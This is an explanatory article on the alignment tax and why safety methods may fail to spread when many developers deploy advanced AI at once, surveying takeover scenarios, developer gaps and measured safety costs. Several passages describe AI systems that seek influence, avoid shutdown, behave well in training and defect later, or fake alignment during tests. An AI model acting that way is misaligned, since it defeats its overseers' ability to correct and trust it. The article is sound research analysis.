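# Alignment tax and the adoption of safety methods when many developers deploy advanced AI at once

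## Many developers deploying advanced AI at the same time

AI alignment means building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Aligning a system may reduce its performance or require more money or time. Researchers call this extra burden, relative to an equally capable unaligned system, the alignment tax. If a single organisation builds advanced AI, it alone decides whether to accept the tax. If many organisations build it at the same time, each decides separately, knowing that a rival may refuse. Some researchers conclude that when many developers compete, the danger depends more on whether all of them use a working safety method than on whether anyone has found one.

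Misalignment can arise without anybody making an obvious mistake, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line. The system tries things, a scoring rule rates the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Sometimes the scoring rule is a poor stand-in for what people want, which researchers call outer misalignment. For example, a policing system that earns reward when reported crime falls can score well by discouraging reports. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some goal of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, that happened to go along with good scores during training.

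Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts days or months. In a multipolar takeoff, several developers hold comparably capable systems and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar takeoff, a single developer or system can dictate to the rest. Speed and the number of contenders are separate, though a very fast takeoff leaves rivals little time to copy whatever started it.

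In a unipolar world, where one developer is far ahead of the rest, the risk from misalignment depends mainly on whether that developer has an alignment method that works and uses it. If it does, the rest of the industry matters much less, since the leader's systems can probably contain whatever the others release later. If instead ten developers are equally advanced and one of them publishes a method that reliably keeps systems aligned, its own systems become safe, but the other nine developers' systems remain as dangerous as before until each developer decides to use the method.

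### Why slow takeover stories need competition

In 2021 Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke compared seven scenarios in which AI systems take control of the future from people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written three of them, Andrew Critch two and Daniel Kokotajlo one. The seventh is an older scenario, familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single system becomes vastly capable almost overnight. The table follows their comparison on the points relevant here.

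| Scenario | Speed | Who ends up dominant | Competitive pressure the story needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One system | Little: the system takes over before anyone can respond |
| Flash economy | Fast (months) | Many systems | Strong: early benefits deter governments from interfering |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many systems | Strong, though few visible accidents put it to the test |
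| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many systems | Strong enough to outlast small public disasters |
| Production Web | Slow | Many systems | Very strong: people can see control slipping away |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many systems | Strong: deployment goes on despite damage already done |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One system | A race for military or economic dominance |

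In the brain-in-a-box story, people have no time to respond after the first bad decision. In a slow story, they have years. Accidents happen, engineers patch them with more or less success, and newspapers presumably notice. A slow story therefore has to explain why so many companies and governments keep deploying systems they have watched misbehave. Martin and Clarke observe that slow stories use competitive pressure to explain this, while fast stories use speed to explain why people don't correct the first mistake.

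It is a large assumption that developers will forgo the advantages of deploying unsafe AI, and history offers evidence for and against it. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars where a few would have given a temporary advantage, because the danger was too plain. But industrial countries kept burning coal and oil after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. The benefits were immediate and went to whoever burned the fuel, while the harm came later and fell on everybody. Which of these cases AI resembles depends on how soon the damage from a misaligned system appears and how much of it falls on the company that deployed it.

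Researchers took the slow scenarios about as seriously as the sudden one. In a survey, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among different causes. On average, the respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to the scenario in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* and 16% to the one in the second.

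*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. Machine learning makes companies much better at raising profits and police forces much better at lowering complaints, but it helps less with what those numbers were meant to measure. People correct the worst divergences for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human judgement. A state that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. The second part adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well in training and in their first jobs because that is how they gain influence, and they stop behaving well when a war or a cyberattack has made recovery impossible.

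*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) gives a more commercial example, in which several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that automate their decisions outpace those that do not, so nearly all of them automate. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, and make large amounts of cheap goods while regulators lose track of how the goods are produced. Some countries relax their rules to attract these firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or become less important. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them.

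Critch tells the story in three versions that all end the same way. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate themselves rather than being bypassed. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It might even be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one person away. On this view, fixing or shutting down one company's systems would do similarly little to change the outcome.

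Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they can't simply call a halt, because they have no other way of getting the work done and the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

A good objection to the Production Web is that competition alone does not explain the disaster. An aligned firm could automate just as completely, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently, and its owners could spend the proceeds on things that people need. Competition would push such firms out only if being aligned put them at a disadvantage, a condition that is explicit in the argument about adoption.

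### The argument

Call a developer that applies a given safety method to the systems it deploys an adopter, and one that does not a non-adopter. The argument then runs:

1. Several developers reach dangerous capability close together.
2. A safer system costs more than an equally capable unsafe one.
3. A developer that pays the extra cost loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. The misaligned systems of a few non-adopters can endanger everyone.
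5. Safety methods do not reach every developer unaided.

Therefore the risk depends less on whether a safety method exists than on whether every competitor uses it.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Without the fourth, a careless developer would mostly hurt itself and its customers, and careful developers could ignore it. Without the fifth, a good method would spread like any other good engineering practice, and the only problem would be inventing one. The second and third give the usual reason a method fails to spread, but the conclusion could hold without them, because a method that has no alignment tax still goes unused if its inventor keeps it secret or a rival thinks the danger is imaginary. The conclusion is also comparative, and the argument is strongest where a workable method exists or nearly does, since nobody can adopt a method that does not exist.

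The first premise differs from the others because it concerns whether there will be many developers to worry about. If it is false, the argument reduces to the questions about a single organisation.

### How far apart the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October 2026, with 169 points each. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166.

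So three companies stood within three points of one another, a gap that probably means little. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for models from spring 2026 are about ten points wide; GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 158 with a range from 155 to 166. The order also changes with the subject. When GPT-6 Astra first took the overall lead, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

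How many companies count as developers of advanced AI depends on the cutoff. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive sellers of closed models and described the field of open models as far more crowded. Epoch AI's spring scores show a similar pattern, with models from OpenAI at 159, Google at 157, Anthropic at 156 and Meta at 155, followed by the Chinese companies Moonshot at 152 and Alibaba and Z.ai at 150. All seven developers are within ten points of one another, but a count that required parity would include only the top three or four.

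Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them, make the count even harder. Each download creates another potential deployer, who may remove the original developer's safety training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the frontier by counting the days between the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score and the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 95. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no newer open model had scored higher, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

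Measuring from the release of weights slightly overstates the gap between the companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Moonshot unveiled its model on 23 October, before releasing the weights, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At that point it ranked above GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. Moonshot was therefore about seven weeks behind Anthropic. Google was six weeks behind, with the public release on 13 October of Gemini 4 Argon, which equalled Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index.

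Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In cybersecurity, where a dangerous capability is easiest to recognise, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on the eight whose questions are private. One likely reason is that some developers, deliberately or not, train on material close to the public questions. Premise 1 is much harder to defend if the gap is eight or ten months than if it is two.

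But the premise concerns dangerous capability, and a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Barry places Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model built them by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. This was misuse in a laboratory rather than misalignment, and it is a long way from an AI takeover. It does show that developers behind the frontier can reach the same level of dangerous capability as the leader within months.

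Whether developers are "close together" depends on how long takeoff lasts. If AI takes three or four years to go from human level to far beyond it, gaps of six weeks to ten months fall well within that period, and half a dozen or more developers will be deploying dangerous systems before it ends. If the critical period lasts a few weeks, even the gap between Google and Anthropic would be long enough to determine the outcome.

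### Whether one developer could still pull away

All of these measurements compare products that customers can use. A company may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released, as Raschka acknowledges, and how far its rivals are from that model is unknown. This matters because the most plausible way to gain a decisive lead is through internal use. A company whose AI does most of its research can keep its best system private, use it to develop the next one, and release a weaker one for revenue. Public comparisons would still show many developers close together.

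Martin and Clarke describe how a small lead might grow in Kokotajlo's scenario, where one project wins despite a gradual takeoff. If AI makes research inside the leading company ten times faster, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the whole economy also sped up tenfold, the leader would gain no advantage, because rivals would copy, hire and buy chips ten times faster too, making a three-month lead ten times harder to keep. But copying depends on people changing jobs, factories delivering chips and investors providing money, and these probably speed up less than research on a computer does. A faster takeoff therefore makes a single winner more likely, though nobody can estimate well by how much.

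Revenue could reinforce the lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a first technical area where closed laboratories can clearly dominate open models, possibly by training directly on user feedback. It treats the longer contest as economic, with revenue paying for further investment. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the United States already has 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022, that China has about 10%, and that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, five points above October's joint leaders and above the earlier trend.

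Together these arguments make a serious case, but they do not all favour the same winner. User feedback and revenue favour closed developers over open ones, and chips favour American companies over Chinese ones. Neither does much to separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have customers, money and American data centres. Fable 5.2's jump is one data point, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with it at the top of the index. Only the argument from accelerating research suggests how one of these three companies could pull well ahead of the other two, and it depends on private information about how much faster research already goes inside each company and how much of the gain its rivals share.

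It is also unclear how large a lead a project would need to overrule everyone else. On an economic view, it would need a substantial share of the world's output or computing power, and no company is near that. But Hitler had almost no power in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later. A modest lead in the right ability, such as persuasion or cyberattack, might give a project more power than the economic view suggests.

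The scenarios that Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten, after talking to Kokotajlo and others, instead assume continuous progress and between 3 and 10 companies able to train the largest models, so no single model gets the chance to seize the most advanced technology for itself. In the scenarios, power passes gradually from many actors to AI over a few hectic years. The evidence from late 2026 fits these scenarios better than one with a runaway leader, at least for public models.

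A lead by itself would not make the world unipolar. If one company moved a year ahead tomorrow, Moonshot and Z.ai would still eventually reach its present level, and would then face the same decision about whether to adopt safety methods despite the alignment tax. The leader could prevent this only by using its advantage to stop them or by persuading a government to do so.

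## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

The second premise of the argument is that a safer system takes more resources to build than an equally capable unsafe one. An early version of this idea focused on development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both projects have access to the same techniques and similar computers. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

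The case rests mostly on comparisons with other engineering. Keeping a rocket from exploding accounts for most of its cost, and NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. A careful AI project would have to build extra parts for monitoring the system, test for longer and reject fast solutions that nobody could inspect. If people had to approve the system's important actions, that would slow it down too. These demands make some delay very likely. The 50% figure is much less certain, because Yudkowsky offered it as a common-sense minimum and had no data from finished AGI projects.

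Christiano widened the idea from time to cost in general and popularized the term in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference and an accompanying post, *AI alignment landscape*. At one extreme, there is no tax because an aligned system is as good, as cheap and as quick to build as an unaligned one, so nobody has a selfish reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, nobody can build an aligned system, so a developer must deploy an unaligned system or none.

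Between the extremes, people can pay the tax or reduce it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists Christiano's options for each. Paying might mean persuading individual developers to accept the tax, or helping groups of them agree to accept it. To reduce the tax, technical researchers can improve kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read, until these rival the usual kind, or find ways to align the usual kind. Either response makes adoption easier, but they are not interchangeable. If the tax is infinite, paying it means not building the system at all, and a coalition that would accept a 5% tax may well break up rather than agree to that.

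According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues first studied the tax in language models in 2021. Research on language models has mostly been about lost ability rather than years of delay, and some of it uses the name "safety tax".

### Leike's three taxes

A safety method can make a model less capable, more expensive to develop or slower to release, and its effect can be small in one of these respects and severe in another. Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, named these three effects in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the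 calendar time between having a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and having one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller percentage for a larger model, though companies may choose to spend more on aligning a more valuable product. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later do it in three by reusing code and data.

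Development costs also include the work of fitting a method into an existing training pipeline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data and needs no new algorithm. The paper presents this simplicity, and the fact that the method reduces general ability only slightly, as reasons developers might use it.

Leike considered the performance tax the most worrying of the three in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily between similar products and even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. A company without competitors would still want to avoid all three, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay means lost sales.

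Automated alignment research, in which AI systems themselves work on the alignment problem, is different because those systems do not have to win customers. Leike imagined that each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of such research, which without a tax would cost 1% as much as developing the new system. A performance tax of 1,000% adds another 10%, for a total of 11%. If people instead need to find a single solution that works for all later systems, they have to raise enough money for it in time. The tax makes that solution more expensive, but they could still afford it unless the untaxed cost was already close to the most they could raise. Leike concluded that a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

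The 100-fold figure is plausible for a one-off solution but much less plausible for work that must be repeated for every generation of systems. If research costing 1% of a system's development became 100 times as expensive, it would cost as much as the system itself, and developers would have to pay that again for the next system. If alignment research falls behind, developers would also have to slow or pause work on more capable AI, which Leike regarded as a very difficult coordination problem.

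### Measuring lost performance

The simplest measure of a performance tax is the drop in a test score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model afterwards. A model that scores 80 before and 77 after has a tax of 3 points.

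Some of a drop like this may come from clumsy training rather than a deep conflict between safety and ability. Sun and colleagues attribute much of it to a kind of forgetting, in which safety training changes parameters that the model's general skills depend on. They also list poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and the sensitivity of the tests as causes.

Researchers also differ in how they treat a rising score. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a rise makes the tax negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), a study of models that reason step by step before answering, counts a tax only when reasoning gets worse, so the lowest possible figure is zero. Averaging figures of the second kind would include every loss but no gains, and so overstate the average tax.

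A drop in score also means little unless we know how much safer the model became. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes choosing a safety target, such as a maximum rate of bad answers, and then measuring how much ability is lost in reaching it, or the amount of training compute equivalent to that loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, favours measuring safety and usefulness together, and finds no reason to assume that making a model safer must make it less useful.

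Leike preferred a measure that is easier to convert into money: the percentage of extra computing the aligned model needs, each time it is used, to perform as well as the unaligned one. One way to use the extra computing is to generate several answers and keep the best.

Suppose the aligned model matches the unaligned model only if it always writes two answers and keeps the better one. It then writes twice as many answers, so the tax is 100%. If instead one answer is enough on 90% of tasks and the other 10% need four, a hundred tasks take 90 + 40 = 130 answers. The unaligned model would write 100, so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case, but a reader pointed out that this counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. In general, if a share p of tasks needs n answers each and the rest need one, the tax is p × (n − 1),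 plus any overhead from picking the best answer.

Points on a test do not convert into extra computing at a fixed rate. Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every task, makes independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer. If safety training lowers its success rate from 84% to 60%, allowing a second attempt restores the original rate, because both attempts fail only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A second attempt also makes up for a drop from 99% to 90%, because both attempts then fail only 1% of the time. The tax is 100% for both the 24-point drop and the 9-point drop, since each requires twice the computing. If training has completely removed an ability, the tax on that ability is infinite, even if the average score has barely changed, because no number of attempts will restore it.

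### Taxes and competitiveness

An alignment tax is the difference between a system and the one the same developer could have built without the safety method. Customers, however, compare the system with what rivals are selling. A company with a year's lead can therefore incur a large tax and still have the best model, while one far behind can fail to attract customers even if its tax is zero.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) distinguishes how well a system performs against its rivals, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon developers can create it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced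 AI to do. The three sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

| What a safety method might change | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the finished system works | Performance tax | Performance-competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
| How much it costs to build | Development tax | Cost-competitiveness | Training competitiveness |
| How soon it is ready | Time-to-deployment tax | Date-competitiveness | Training competitiveness |

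The fit is loose for running costs. Kokotajlo includes them in cost-competitiveness, while Leike's computing measure uses them to express a loss of performance.

Kokotajlo's division is useful because the importance of delay, price and capability depends on the scenario. In a fast takeoff where the first system past some threshold wins, a project whose AI is twice as capable and half the price but arrives 100 days late will lose. If AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of capability and price spread furthest. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, each side needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and their price matters much less.

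In a comment under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano preferred to combine cost and performance into a single percentage of overhead, because developers can usually trade one for the other. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate depends on the scenario. In the gradual takeover, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter, while in the struggle between factions it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. A single percentage can therefore mislead when used across several scenarios, though it is convenient within one.

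Hubinger's test of training competitiveness assumes that a developer has a reasonable lead, so it is hard to meet when many developers are close together. If companies are six or seven weeks apart, a method that adds three months would erase the leader's advantage, however good the resulting system was. The leader would keep its lead if every rival took on the same delay.

### What the tax leaves out

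A company's total safety spending is a poor measure of the alignment tax. Some of it pays for things an unaligned product would also need, such as human ratings that make a model more useful. Some may fund research for the distant future. Leike did not think the search for a permanent solution belonged in the budget for today's models, which do not need one. The total also excludes lost capability and lost sales, which may be the larger part of the tax.

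The alignment tax only partly overlaps with the cost of obeying the law. If a law requires developers to use an alignment method, the cost of the method counts as both. The cost of filing required reports isn't part of the tax, because filing them doesn't make a system more aligned. A company that aligns its models voluntarily pays the tax even where no law requires it to. Both costs are separate from the harm that people who never used a system suffer when its developer decides not to pay the tax and the system is misaligned.

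Refusals of legitimate requests are part of the performance tax if a safety method causes them, but they are only part of it. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open-weight models with versions whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They asked both versions harmless questions that sounded dangerous, in six languages, and had another AI model choose the more helpful answer. They measured how much safety reduced helpfulness by the share of comparisons that the modified version won. That share was generally higher in languages other than English.

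Refusals accounted for most of the difference in alignment tax between languages on the questions closest to the boundary of what is safe, and for little of it on two other sets of questions. On those two sets, the aligned models answered, but their answers were often less practical or covered less ground, which a count of refusals alone would not have shown.

A bigger problem with using such figures in an argument about AI takeover is that training a model to refuse mostly stops people from misusing it, which is different from stopping the model from pursuing its own goals. Sun and colleagues, *SAVeR²* and Yoon and colleagues all deal largely with harmful requests. Their results are useful evidence about the alignment tax of making a commercial chatbot safer, but they bear only indirectly on the tax of preventing the disasters in Christiano's and Critch's stories.

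### Choosing the baseline

Sometimes a safety method makes the product better, which means its alignment tax is negative. Developers gain by using such a method, so they need no law or agreement to adopt it. In human evaluations that Leike cites, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although GPT-3 had examples in its prompt to help it.

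But the original GPT-3 was a weak baseline. A pretrained model just continues whatever text it receives, so few companies would now sell one as an assistant. The relevant comparison for adoption is with the best product a company could sell without adopting the safety methods, such as a model trained to be helpful but without content restrictions. Compared with that product, the restrictions may carry a positive tax, even though a model with both helpfulness training and restrictions easily outperforms a pretrained one. Leike acknowledged that the favourable figures for InstructGPT did not account for these restrictions.

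Yoon and colleagues' baseline is closer to a model a company might sell, since it keeps the instruction-following training and loses mainly the refusals. Sun and colleagues define the tax against a pretrained model, but they experiment on two models, from Alibaba and Meta, that had already learned to follow instructions. Two papers can therefore both report an "alignment tax" while comparing quite different pairs of models.

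The loss of a skill is harder to classify when the developer removes it on purpose. Suppose a company leaves material about making pathogens out of its training data, and the model's score on a biology test falls. Under Leike's definition, this is a performance tax on that ability, whatever people use it for. Yoon and colleagues count a loss only where a helpful answer would have been safe, and they exclude training-data filtering altogether. One could also object that the company has limited what the model can do without aligning it.

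Which answer is best depends on the purpose. To judge whether society is better off, it makes sense to count the worse answers the vaccine researcher gets and ignore those the poisoner gets. To predict whether companies will use the method, one has to count the loss of everything customers would have paid for, including abilities that nobody else wants them to have.

### Why the future tax is hard to estimate

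These measurements come from models whose work people can still mostly check. Leike expected current techniques to stop working at some point, because they depend on people judging a model's answers, and more capable models will do tasks that people struggle to judge. Developers would then need AI systems to help with the evaluation, and the infrastructure to do this well did not exist when Leike wrote. The alignment tax measured for today's techniques is therefore weak evidence of how large the tax will be for the techniques that replace them.

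A low tax can also mean that a method is not working. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training seemed to impose little tax on Alibaba's Qwen3 in some languages, but only because the model's safeguards often failed to engage in those languages. A much more capable model could produce a more extreme version of this result by pretending to be aligned during tests. It would pass the safety evaluation with no loss of ability, so the measured tax would be zero.

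Even for methods that work, small models can be a misleading guide to large ones. Canale supposes that the effort needed to keep a given risk below a target grows as a × N^α, where N is the model's size or capability. If the budget grows in proportion to N, alignment takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Different risks can have different exponents, and the effort for the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total, even if it is too small to notice at first.

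Suppose addressing one risk takes 100 × N^0.5 units of effort and addressing another takes N^1.5, where N is the model's size. At N = 1 they take 100 units and 1 unit, so the total seems to grow roughly with the square root of size. At N = 10,000 they take 10,000 and 1,000,000 units. Extending the trend from the small model would have predicted a total of about 11,000 units, roughly a ninetieth of the true figure.

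Measured results so far are milder than this example. In open-weight models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, Canale found an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting expressed risky attitudes. Canale also cites a more encouraging older result, in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion. But the effort in Canale's experiments grew faster among the larger models, and the results for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, were too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The exponents also belong to particular methods, so a better technique could make a trend that looked unmanageable manageable.

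## What safety methods cost in today's models

OpenAI's InstructGPT gave researchers an early chance to measure the alignment tax on a commercial product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 requests, reinforcing the kinds of answer that the reward model scored highly.

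This made the model worse on several standard tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | After feedback training with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that often need arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
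| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of a simple fix, in which OpenAI also kept training GPT-3 on text from its original pretraining data during practice, using eight passages for every practice answer. OpenAI had tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but in its smallest model even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the lost scores.

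Some of the tax remained. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in the old text brought it back only to 15.2. The mixing also doubled the training time, so OpenAI had turned part of a performance tax into a development tax. That was a good trade because this training took little compute. The final runs of imitation and practice took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5–20% in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is higher, presumably because it includes researchers' time and payments to raters. The nine-month delay may have been the larger burden.

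InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores probably mattered little to OpenAI's customers. Only about 18% of their requests involved classification or answering questions, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so in their judgment the training improved responses more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

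Most of the gain was in helpfulness, though. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer had to come from a supplied text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but only when prompted to be respectful, and it was no less biased. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in the training data. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that the benefits of teaching a model to do what users ask can outweigh the drawbacks, but weaker evidence that the same is true of teaching it to refuse.

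### Larger models and smaller losses

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether the alignment tax depends on a model's size. It compared models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a very mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of programming problems, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes scored slightly lower with the prompt, though the format of the questions affected scores much more.

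In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models to be both helpful and harmless. They compared average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and language before and after the training. Small models scored much lower afterwards. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when given no worked examples, and about the same when given some. The same training also improved models that had specialised in programming. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training would compromise a model's abilities.

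That answer depends partly on the baseline, which was again a raw pretrained model. It also covers two conflicting aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly to recognise helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless response, and the reverse was also true. Large reward models trained on both kinds of data did well, but a company that did not care what its model helped people do would have no reason to train for both aims.

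Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This applies to much of the later work, which uses open-weight models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the alignment tax still shrinks as models grow, as it did in early work, results from the smallest of these models may overstate the tax on a frontier system.

### Reasoning models

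Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and training a model to do this can undo its earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba with s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had trained to reason. They then trained s1.1-32B further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal, while those in SafeChain have long chains of reasoning. The table shows each model's average accuracy on three math and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

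| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had raised accuracy by 22.6 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9, leaving the model less accurate on these tests than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen. For each one-point reduction in harmful answers, accuracy fell by about half a point with DirectRefusal and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain. Nobody knows how much accuracy the model would have lost if SafeChain had been used to bring harmful answers below 1%, so SafeChain may not be the better choice at every level of safety.

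The loss in capability also varied between models. On a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the score on the science test GPQA by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On another model, LIMO32B, it lowered the score by eight points without improving safety, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain, so the reasoning resembled text the model might have produced itself.

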